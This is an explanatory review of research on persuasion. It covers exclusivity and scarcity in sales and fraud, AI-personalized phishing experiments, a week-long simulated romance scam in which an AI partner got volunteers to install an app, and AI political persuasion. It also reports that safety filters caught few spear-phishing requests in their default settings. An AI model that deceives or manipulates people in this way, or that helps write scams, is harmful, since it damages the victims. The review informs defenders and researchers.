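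People who defined themselves through their groups did not share this preference, perhaps because an open offer suited their wish for harmony with others. Upshaw and colleagues add that, among people who already had a relationship with the seller, exclusive promotions appealed more to men than to women.

If Ruth thinks of herself mainly as an archivist, "all archivists are welcome" might therefore appeal to her at least as much as "one of twelve". These results also concern how favorably people judged a promotion, not whether they accepted it.

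Exclusive offers can also backfire with people who do not get them. Upshaw and colleagues warn that invitation-only promotions may alienate some customers. An experiment that measures only recipients' reactions will miss any resentment among the rest. This matters less for a private email than for a store discount, because people who never received the email may not know it exists. It would start to matter if Ruth mentioned her invitation to an uninvited colleague.

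Shops offer another kind of exclusivity when they label products as available "only at" one chain. The label might add value even when the product barely differs from the standard one. Upshaw and colleagues cite experiments by Carpenter and others in which people valued a feature even after learning that it made no difference to the product. But a feature that distracts from the product's purpose can put buyers off. Other research found that stocking more unique products can make shoppers more conscious of price, because they cannot check what competitors charge.

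The spread of store-exclusive products is poor evidence that the word "exclusive" persuades anyone. Retailers adopted them largely to stop shoppers from examining a product in the store and then buying it for less online. The American chain Target asked its suppliers in a letter for special products that would protect it from such price comparisons. An exclusive film edition can make prices harder to compare even if no customer cares about the label.

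### Why evidence about scarcity only partly applies

Much more research exists on scarcity in general. An early meta-analysis by Michael Lynn (1991) found a correlation of r = .12 between scarcity and how valuable people thought a product was. By the same conversion used for the matching results, the median person who saw the scarce version would value it more than about 60% of those who saw the ordinary one. Results varied between experiments more than chance would explain, but Lynn had too few experiments to work out why.

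Barton and colleagues pooled 416 effects of scarcity on purchase intentions from 131 studies. They distinguished three sources of scarcity and argue that these work for different reasons.

| Source of scarcity | Example | Why it may appeal | Where Barton and colleagues found it most effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | "Nearly sold out" | Many other people want it | Practical products |
| Limited supply | "We made only 500" | Owning it sets the buyer apart | Experiences, such as concerts |
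| A deadline | "Ends on Friday" | The buyer would regret missing it | Purchases that buyers care a lot about |

Only limited supply closely resembles exclusivity. High demand suggests almost the opposite, since many people already own a product that has nearly sold out. A deadline excludes nobody who acts in time. If "nearly sold out" increases sales in an experiment, the result may therefore show that Ruth follows the crowd. That would be a reason to tell her how many archivists had signed up, but it is little evidence of whether she would like to be one of only twelve.

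Scarcity seems to increase purchases more overall when it comes from high demand, the source that looks least like exclusivity. Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity*, found that people were more likely to buy a scarce product when high demand had made it scarce than when the seller had restricted supply.

A well-known cookie experiment had a similar result. Stephen Worchel, who also led the 1975 censorship study, and two colleagues asked people to rate a cookie from a jar of ten or a jar of two. Participants rated the same cookie as more desirable when it came from the jar of two. For some participants, the researchers began with a jar of ten and then swapped it for a jar of two. *Influence* reports that the cookies received their highest ratings when the researchers attributed the swap to demand from other tasters, and lower ratings when they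 attributed it to a mistake. Both groups were left with two cookies, so popularity or competition must have raised the ratings.

*The Effects of Product Scarcity on Consumer Behavior* (Oruc, 2015), a meta-analysis of research from 1968 to 2014, found that scarcity made products seem more exclusive and increased purchases, purchase intentions and the price people were willing to pay. Oruc treated perceived exclusiveness as one of these outcomes, so the analysis does not show that people bought more because the products felt exclusive. Scarcity also made products seem more popular, which could equally explain the purchases. To show that the feeling of exclusivity causes people to buy, researchers would have to change that feeling while holding perceived popularity constant.

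Oruc's findings suggest where exclusivity might help. Limited supply improved attitudes most for conspicuous products, those other people can see. For inconspicuous products, scarcity raised purchase intentions more when it came from high demand. If exclusivity works by conferring status, it should do more for an invitation that Ruth can mention to colleagues than for one nobody will hear about.

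People also discount scarcity when they recognize it as a sales tactic. *Scarcity Appeals in Advertising* (2016) found that such appeals worked better when people expected the product to be scarce, and that prompting people to think about persuasion tactics could eliminate the benefit. Keeping their minds busy could restore it. A claim of exclusivity may follow the same pattern. Ruth might well wonder why a recorded webinar is limited to twelve people, though she has no reason to doubt the same limit for a hands-on workshop. She is less likely to question the webinar's limit if she reads the invitation between two meetings.

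### Exclusivity and secrecy in fraud

Fraudsters often claim exclusivity. Financial regulators warn investors about supposed inside tips and invitation-only investment groups, and consumer agencies warn about callers who insist on secrecy. These warnings show that a tactic is common among reported frauds, but not that it works, because they seldom include people who received the same message and ignored it. If 60 of 100 victims said the caller told them to keep quiet, and 60 of every 100 people who hung up had heard the same thing, the request for secrecy would have made no difference.

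Rhoads and Cialdini give a reason to think that a tactic many professionals have used for years probably works. Salespeople and fundraisers depend on getting people to say yes, so those who use poor methods either drop them or go out of business, while new trainees learn the good methods. They also cite research in department stores, where clerks sold more clothing when they used scarcity or any of five other principles of influence.

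The argument is weaker for exclusivity in fraud. A seller can try two pitches on similar customers and learn which one does better, but someone who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people cannot tell whether the few who replied did so because of the word "exclusive". Including the word also takes no effort, so fraudsters could keep using it for years even if it doesn't help.

Experiments with simulated phishing avoid this problem by comparing messages directly. *Breaching the Human Firewall* (Butavicius et al., 2016) asked people to judge whether links in emails were safe. The emails relied on authority, scarcity or social proof (evidence that other people are doing the same thing). Authority was the most effective at convincing people that a link was safe. Judging a link safe is close to trusting it, but the participants knew they were evaluating emails.

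Lin and colleagues (2019) measured behavior instead, in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*. For 21 days they sent simulated phishing emails to 158 internet users who did not know the messages were part of the study, and recorded who clicked. About 43% clicked at least once. A 2017 report on the experiment found that younger adults were most susceptible to emails that used scarcity, while older adults were most susceptible to emails that used reciprocation, the wish to return a favor.

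One study measured people's judgments and the other counted their clicks, so the results are compatible. Someone might doubt a link and still click on it to avoid missing a deadline. But neither study separated exclusive access from other kinds of scarcity, so they don't show whether "only you have been invited" would work better than "this offer ends tonight".

Requests for secrecy can do more than make information feel exclusive. *Influence* describes an old fraud in which a well-dressed man tells an elderly widow that he is auditing her bank. He says he suspects an employee of tampering with accounts, possibly including hers, and asks her to help catch the thief by withdrawing her savings. She brings the money home and waits with him. A man dressed as a bank guard then arrives, tells her that her account is fine and takes the cash, supposedly to return it to the vault.

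The widow in Cialdini's example hears confidential news and gets a special part in the investigation, so the pretext includes both exclusive information and personal selection. But he uses the fraud to illustrate authority, and the suit and uniform may account for most of its success. The story also gives her a reason not to call the bank, since the person who answers might be the thief. Calling would have exposed the fraud, but Cialdini notes that victims often never think of it.

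Secrecy could increase compliance even in someone who doesn't feel privileged. A person who promises to tell nobody about an investment loses the chance to hear a sister or an accountant say that it sounds like a fraud. Secrecy may also make a relationship more attractive, as research cited by Rhoads and Cialdini found for secret romances. This effect could matter in romance scams.

Short experiments are likely to miss the effect of cutting people off from advice. Someone who decides alone at a screen within a few minutes would not have consulted anyone anyway, so asking for secrecy doesn't deprive them of advice. The effect should appear when people have a day or two to decide and can talk to anyone, as they usually can before moving their savings.

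## How much does personalization help AI-written phishing and scams?

Phishing emails are designed to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away information such as a password. Experiments with simulated phishing measure what people do, but a click is imperfect evidence that they trusted the email, because people also click out of curiosity or in a hurry.

### From friends' names to automated emails

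The best-known early experiment, by Jagatic and colleagues (2007), predates language models. The researchers used social networks to identify students' friends, then sent the students phishing emails that seemed to come from those friends. This social context raised the success rate from 16% to 72%, according to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026). The apparent sender made these emails personal, so the students may simply have trusted their friends. Most of the AI experiments used unfamiliar senders, who could not benefit from that trust.

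Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear-phishing emails that AI had researched and written without human help. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of email.

| Email | Whom it was fitted to | Clicked |
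|---|---|---|
| Adapted from ordinary spam | People at universities, loosely | 12% |
| Written by human experts | Students and researchers as a group | 54% |
| Written by AI | The individual | 54% |
| Written by AI and corrected by a human | The individual | 56% |

The 42-percentage-point gap between the AI emails and the spam is not all due to personalization. The spam also differed in topic and writing quality, and the study included no generic AI-written email. The human experts wrote a single email for everyone in their group, and it did as well as the emails that AI had tailored to each person. Suiting a message to a narrow audience may therefore achieve much of what individual tailoring does, though Heiding and colleagues point out that this would be harder with a more varied audience.

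The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each. At that size, a measured rate of 54% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 35% to 70%, so the experiment cannot show that AI and human experts were equally good. It does offer some evidence that the personal details mattered to readers. Among people who explained their reaction afterwards, about 40% of those who got AI emails said personalization had increased their trust, compared with about 20% of those who got the experts' email and none of those who got the spam.

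In an experiment from the year before, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), emails written by GPT-4 drew clicks from 30–44% of recipients, while emails that people wrote using an established method drew 69–79%. By 2024 the gap had closed, partly because the human emails did worse. The emails and participants had also changed, so the two experiments are a poor measure of how fast the models improved.

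Even generic AI emails get some clicks. In 2025 Heiding helped the news agency Reuters test nine phishing emails written by chatbots on 108 older American volunteers. About 11% of them, or roughly 12 people, clicked, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, and five of the nine emails drew at least one click. That is too few people to rank the chatbots. Reuters did not compare personalized emails with generic ones, so the test does not measure how much personalization adds.

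### The largest field experiment

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. About half of the employees had public information online that the researchers could link to their email addresses. Most of these people received an email that a language model wrote from that information. One hundred received an email that a security researcher wrote by hand from the same kind of information, and 600 received a generic email. Employees without such information also received a generic email.

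| Email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper's headline rate for AI-personalized emails is 10.0%, slightly lower than the rate in the table because it counts all 3,310 emails sent, including those that never arrived. The two kinds of generic email had a combined rate of 3.9%.

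The paper reports that personalization multiplied clicks by 2.74, while dividing 10.0% by 3.9% gives about 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the institute where some of the researchers work, gives 2.4. These figures come from the same experiment but compare different groups.

| Comparison | Click rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All personalized emails, including those written by a human, with all generic emails | 10.8% and 3.9% | 2.74 |
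| AI-personalized emails with all generic emails | 10.4% and 3.9% | 2.6 |
| AI-personalized emails sent with human-written generic emails delivered | 10.0% and 4.1% | 2.4 |
| AI-personalized emails with generic emails, among people with public information only | 10.4% and 5.9% | 1.8 |

The last ratio is the fairest estimate of the effect of AI personalization. The other comparisons mix two populations, because people without public information could only get generic emails. These people clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people with public information. More of the emails sent to them also failed to arrive, so perhaps some of them rarely used their accounts. Including them makes generic phishing look less effective than it was among people an attacker could target personally.

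Among people with public information, personalization therefore added about 4.5 percentage points, or one extra click for every 22 emails delivered. Only 32 people in this group clicked on a generic email, so the ratio of 1.8 is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.25 to 2.5. The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the paper's abstract overstates it with the phrase "almost triples".

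Even this comparison changed more than the personal details. One generic email was about a password and the other about a survey, while the model could choose a topic and sender to suit each recipient. Some people may have clicked because an academic invitation appealed to them more than a survey, and they might also have clicked on an invitation written for someone else. Adding a group that received emails with the wrong personal details would have tested this.

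The university had warned employees a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made them more careful and lowered the absolute click rates. It also let the emails past its spam filter, but this raised the rates little, if at all, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tried it.

Human personalization did even better, at 24.2%, although with 99 delivered emails the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%. A phishing expert spent five minutes researching each person and two minutes writing the email. The expert had no more information than the models did, so the advantage probably came from better judgment about which details to use.

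Czybik and colleagues used small models that could run on a single graphics processor, so this gap does not show the limit of what AI can do. They describe their click rates as a lower bound. In a brief trial, ChatGPT wrote better summaries of people than the small models did. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these, but no experiment of this size has tested them.

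### Why people with longer profiles clicked less

In the university experiment, emails were less convincing when the attacker knew more about the recipient. Czybik and colleagues divided people with public information into three groups by the length of the profile a language model had written about them. Combining the two generic emails gives a baseline for each group.

| Length of profile | Clicked on AI-personalized email | Clicked on generic email | Ratio |
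|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.8 |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% | 1.2 |

Personalization made almost no difference for people with long profiles, and the small gap in the table could easily be chance. The generic groups had only about 180 people each, so the individual ratios are rough, but the drop in clicks on personalized emails is much too large to be chance.

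Czybik and colleagues attribute the drop to how the models handled the information. When a model had only a few facts about someone, it tended to repeat them directly, so the email was short and clearly about that person. When it had many facts, it paraphrased more and strayed from the person's work, so the email was vaguer. Among emails based on long profiles, 70% shared hardly any of their most frequent words with the profile, compared with 65% for short profiles and 62% for medium ones.

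Those differences are in the right direction but look too small to halve the click rate by themselves. Another possibility is that people with long profiles respond differently to invitations. A professor with many publications, for example, may get unsolicited invitations every week and have learned to ignore them. People with long profiles were not noticeably more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, but a habit of ignoring invitations would not protect them from an email about a password.

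The experiment cannot settle the question because the researchers did not assign the amount of information, which depended on the person. They would have to give a model short profiles of some professors and long profiles of others, chosen at random. If the short profiles still produced more clicks, the problem would be in the model, and a better model might fix it.

### What personalization costs

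Czybik and colleagues spent about $120, mostly on computing time, to generate personalized emails for all 4,010 people with public information, or just under three cents each. The human writer needed seven minutes per email, or about half an hour of expert work per click. Heiding and colleagues similarly reported that their automated emails cost about four cents each, while researching and writing one by hand took 34 minutes.

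If personalization adds 4.5 clicks per hundred emails at three cents an email, each extra click costs about 67 cents. This excludes the work of building the system, and a criminal gains nothing from a click unless the victim then gives something away. Still, the low cost may matter more than the higher click rate, because it may well make it worthwhile to target people who were seldom worth half an hour of a fraudster's time, such as an archivist at a county record office.

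### When a detail gives the sender away

The university experiment compared people who had different amounts of information online. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) instead varied how much a model knew about the same person. The researchers asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs and had GPT-4o write simulated phishing emails for each worker. Each worker judged emails at four levels of detail, giving 1,436 ratings.

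| Level | What the model knew | Average rating of how convincing it was (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

People rated level 4 emails 7.6 points more convincing than level 1 emails, after the researchers accounted for each person rating several emails. The odds of intending to click rose by an estimated 28% per level, or about 2.1 times from level 1 to level 4. The percentages in the table give an increase of only 1.6 times. The model's estimate is larger because it describes the change for one person, while the table combines people who varied widely in how willing they were to click.

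The results also do not clearly show the steady climb that an average per level suggests. Only level 4 differed reliably from level 1 in how many people would open the link. Giving the model someone's name, title and duties had at most a modest effect, and most of the gain came when it was also given information about a coworker and a project. Emails that mentioned the coworker did best, at 47.3%, but all of them were level 4, so the survey cannot separate the coworker's effect from the project's.

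Personal details did not always help. When participants explained their reactions, they mentioned personalization or relevance 329 times, and a third of those comments were negative. One person who received a request involving lesson plans said they "[did not] do lesson plans". Another objected, "[I] don't have an events coordination team". Others complained that the details were too vague.

A wrong detail can hurt a phishing email more than a correct one helps it. Many strangers could find out that Ruth works with photographs, so an email that mentions it might come from anyone. But a real colleague would rarely get her job wrong, so a mistake is strong evidence that the sender is a fraud. Each extra detail also adds another chance of a mistake. If a model gets any one detail right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all four details in an email right about 81% of the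 time.

The participants had supplied the facts about their jobs themselves, so many of the mistakes probably came from details GPT-4o added to make a story. A criminal working from old web pages would also start with some wrong facts. Heiding and colleagues found that their system produced an inaccurate profile for 4% of people, which usually meant it had found someone else.

An email with accurate details can also arouse suspicion because it is an email. Of 62 comments about the medium of communication, 58 were negative, often because a real request of that kind would have come by phone or through a workplace chat program. Requests to confirm a password also aroused suspicion, even when the rest of the email fitted well. A model can find Ruth's job on a website, but it is much less likely to find out that her manager never emails documents.

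The survey is more useful for comparing the four levels of detail, which everybody judged under the same conditions, than for estimating how many people would click in real life. Francia and colleagues told participants that the emails were simulated phishing, which may have made them look harder for flaws, but the links did not work, so choosing to open one carried no risk. Participants also had to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting, although many people ignore an email they don't care about. Nearly a third said they would open the link at level 1, while about 4% of the university's employees clicked on a generic email.

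Narrower experiments also suggest that which details an email uses matters more than how many. In *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a 2025 student thesis, AI-written phishing emails tailored to an organization got more employees to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. The thesis suggests that too much personal detail may have caused mistrust, but it did not test this directly.

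With text messages, people showed a similar preference for relevant details over personal ones. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), 25 people ranked 12 messages written for them and marked which ones they would click on. They said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, but only 19% of those about their hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. They would click on 28% of the messages by GPT-4 and 21% of those by students, but the difference could be due to chance. All of the messages were personalized, so the experiment does not show whether they worked better than generic ones would have.

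Language models can still use social media posts to write phishing emails that seem convincing, at least to people who aren't the targets. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write phishing emails based on the public Instagram posts of 200 people. For ethical reasons, they didn't send the emails to those people and instead asked 70 others to judge a sample. These readers rated how suspicious the emails seemed on a five-point scale. The AI emails averaged 2.75, slightly below ordinary office emails at 3.11 and well below real phishing emails at 4.44.

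This comparison mostly shows that the AI emails were better written than the real ones, many of which were clumsy. Among the AI emails, those that seemed more personalized also seemed less suspicious. But the readers did not know the people concerned, so they could not tell whether a detail was wrong. If an email congratulated Ruth on the wrong job, she would notice at once, but a stranger might find it charming.

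### A week of conversation

A scammer who sends an email has to get the details right in advance, but in a longer exchange victims provide the details themselves and the scammer can correct mistakes. Romance scams depend on such exchanges, in which the scammer befriends someone over weeks or months and then steers them toward a fraudulent investment.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) simulated the stage at which such scammers build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, one human and one AI, believing both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human persuaded four (18%). In questionnaires at the end, volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

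This is one of the few experiments on AI and fraud to measure both trust and compliance, and the AI scored higher on both. But the difference in compliance was only six people, and another ten had dropped out before the end, for reasons that the researchers say were unrelated to the study. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle game, and some volunteers may have had more use for the productivity app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced scammers.

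The experiment also did not isolate personalization. Both the AI and the human partners could respond to what a volunteer told them, and there was no generic partner for comparison. The AI's advantage may have come from its attentiveness instead. Volunteers sent it roughly 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone an equally warm and talkative AI partner, but letting only some partners remember what the volunteer had said on earlier days.

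Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 they asked about AI said workers used it daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because forced labor was still cheaper than access to the models. The few cents a personalized email costs are therefore only part of the cost of a scam, which may need thousands of messages to a single victim.

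### Defenses

Some defenses try to stop phishing emails before anyone reads them. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, how suspicious emails were, it detected about 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms about 18 legitimate ones. That is promising, but 18 emails are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The true rate could be around 15%, which would make the filter unusable in an office where nearly all email is legitimate.

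AI companies can also try to block requests to write scam messages. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that three safety filters in their default settings caught between 0% and 19% of the researchers' spear-phishing requests. When the researchers gave the filters a description of this kind of misuse, detection rose to between 84% and 96%. Blocking is difficult because an honest organizer may need the same help to write Ruth a personal invitation. Romance scams are even harder to spot because most of the conversation is just friendly, and the filters that Gressel and colleagues tried detected none of it.

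Czybik and colleagues recommend reducing the published personal information that others can link to an email address. But in their study, people with short profiles clicked on personalized emails twice as often as people with long ones, so cutting a long profile down to a few facts might not help. Removing everything would prevent this kind of personalization, but a university or a record office can't easily hide who works there.

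Training can at least teach people not to treat personal details as proof that a message is genuine. Francia and colleagues advise checking a request through a website or phone number the recipient already knows, instead of judging the email by how well it fits them. If Ruth phones the association on its usual number, how much the sender knew about her glass negatives no longer matters. Freedom of the Press Foundation likewise says in *Ask a security trainer* that AI has made phishing more effective but the defenses remain largely the same.

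Reporting deserves as much attention as clicking, because one report can warn everybody else. In the survey of workers, the share who would report an email fell from about 25% at level 1 to 16% at level 4. Some of that drop came from people who would open the link instead, but those who would not open it were also more inclined to delete the email without reporting it. Organizations that count only clicks would miss this decline in reporting. Townsend (2026), in *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing*, describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that supports measuring reports and leaked passwords as well as clicks.

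Czybik and colleagues put the most weight on limiting the damage, since somebody will eventually click. Requiring a second proof of identity at login means that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Giving each employee access only to the systems they need limits what an intruder can reach. These measures work equally well against generic and personalized phishing, and they don't depend on an employee spotting a good fake.

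## Does personalization make AI arguments more persuasive?

Personal details help a phishing email because they make the sender look genuine. Changing someone's mind about sanctions or food safety is harder. Knowing where someone works might let a stranger pass as their colleague without giving the stranger a better argument about NATO.

In many experiments on this question, people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 after an AI has argued for it. Researchers compare these ratings with those of a control group that got no such argument, and report the difference in percentage points. To find out what personalization adds, they also need to compare the personalized argument with a generic one from the same model.

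### The disagreement of 2024

Two papers published in 2024 seemed to contradict each other about AI microtargeting, the use of personal data to write political messages for individuals or small groups. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word arguments for Americans during a survey. The final sample was 8,587 people. To personalize an argument, GPT-4 was given one to nine facts about the reader from a list of ten, including age, religion, occupation and party. The researchers told it to use these facts to choose its points and tone, but never to mention them. Other people read a generic argument or one fitted to a false profile.

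| Issue | Generic argument | Fitted to the reader | Fitted to a false profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The figures are percentage points of extra support compared with the control group. Generic arguments did best on average, but their lead over the personalized ones could easily be due to chance. Each extra fact added an estimated 0.13 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and no single fact was more useful than the others.

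In the NATO results, arguments fitted to the reader were much more persuasive than those fitted to a false profile, but less persuasive than a generic argument. Testing personalization therefore requires a comparison with a generic argument, not only with a false profile.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may also have misjudged what people of a certain age or party believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. An argument written for a 52-year-old Methodist archivist, for example, might annoy most people who fit that description.

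Hackenburg and Margetts's result does not rule out a small benefit from personalization. Based on the reported p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of nearly one point. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics who had warned against reading too much into the result, and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage.

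Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, reported that people rated AI-written political ads as slightly more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. They used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite real political ads in two versions, one for people high in openness to experience and one for people low in it. The models were given no information about individual readers. For each model, about 800 British participants rated ten ads each for persuasiveness and then took a personality test. With ChatGPT's ads, ratings fell by about 0.03 on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch between the reader's openness and the ad's. With GPT-3's ads, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

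Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up. They calculate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would lift the ratings of about 2,500 people in every 100,000 above the midpoint of the scale. That many votes could decide a close election, but people can find an ad slightly more convincing without changing their vote. They defend their measure with a meta-analysis in which ratings of persuasiveness correlated with attitudes or intentions at r = .41, so the ratings only partly predict either one.

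The two papers' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. One study gave GPT-4 demographic facts and compared its effect on opinions with that of a generic argument. The other matched ads to a personality trait and compared ratings of closer and poorer matches, but did not test a generic AI version. Both sets of results are compatible with a small benefit from personalization.

Later findings are mixed. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither microtargeted nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues. But *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) suggests that where personality matching does help, a warning may not cancel the benefit, because political ads matched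 to people's personalities kept an advantage even when shown with pop-up warnings.

### Debating GPT-4

A persuader can answer objections in a debate but not in an ad. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued a randomly chosen side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

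In the best-known result, GPT-4 with personal facts about the person it was debating had 81% higher odds of increasing that person's agreement with it than a human without those facts. That figure combines the effect of replacing a human with AI and the effect of personal data. Without the facts, GPT-4's odds were an estimated 22% higher than the human's, a difference that could have been chance. Humans did no better with the facts than without them, perhaps because they had only a few minutes to work out how to use them.

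Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of that data. The odds were 49% higher with the data, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. The original paper reported a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that personalized GPT-4 strongly outperformed the generic version. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error, which raised the p-value to 0.07, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and withdrew that conclusion.

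The correction matters less than the change from "significant" to "not significant" might suggest, because a p-value of 0.04 from 150 debates per condition was already weak evidence. The best estimate is still a sizable benefit, but the experiment was too small to measure it precisely.

It is also unclear how GPT-4 used the facts about participants. Its style was much the same with and without them, so Salvi and colleagues suspect that it chose different arguments. The debate format may also have affected the results, because participants had to argue the opposite side, which people reading a chatbot's argument at home don't usually do. In every condition except personalized GPT-4, participants tended to move toward the side they had to defend.

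### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with enough participants to detect much smaller effects. The experiments tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly decided whether each model would use personal data, and tried three ways of using it.

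The simplest method was to add the person's initial level of support for the policy and their explanation of that view to the model's instructions.

Another method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Around half came with the person's starting opinion and explanation, plus age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.

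The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. In half of the conversations, the reward model could use the personal data in its scoring.

Across all three methods, personal data increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any experiment. The gain was less than a twentieth of the total effect, since the average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. It would also fall well within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts had not ruled out.

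The 0.43-point estimate is the most precise so far, but it measures only what a profile adds to a conversation in which people can already explain themselves. A chatbot without personal data can still tailor its arguments to what people tell it. If Ruth says she opposes a new bypass because it would run past her mother's house, her reason is more useful to the chatbot than her age or party.

Conversation had a much larger effect than personalization. Talking with GPT-4o moved people's views 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. This advantage may come partly from answering each person's objections and partly from having room for more arguments, but the experiments don't show how much each contributes.

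| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving it personal data | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Replacing an older version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

Both versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the last difference seems to come from post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training and instructions matter more than personalization. The results for GPT-4o and the open models support this, but for commercial models, adding the reward model gained only 0.63 points, which is not clearly more than the gain from personal data.

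Two of the tested instructions also called for a kind of tailoring. Moral reframing ties a policy to values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

### Many facts instead of the right ones

The most successful instruction told models to provide facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, such as a statistic or a statement about what a law requires, and found that instructions producing more claims were also more persuasive. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. At that rate, one or two more claims would add as much persuasion as giving the model a person's whole profile.

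The number of claims accounted for about 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion between versions of the chatbot. This does not prove that the claims caused these differences, because an instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more confident or better organized. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared instructions and when they added the reward model, which makes a coincidence less likely.

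Models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with people at changing opinions on British policies. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. None of the experiments varied how much the persuader knew about the other person, so they do not measure the effect of personalization. They do show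 that AI can out-persuade experts without it.

The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. In one experiment, the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater. It then made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

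When the AI was slowed down, the largest drops were in how strong people found its arguments and how much they felt they had learned, at about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Feeling understood dropped by about 7 points, but it should have dropped most if the AI had been persuading people by making them feel understood. The constraint changed both speed and length, so it is unclear which mattered more.

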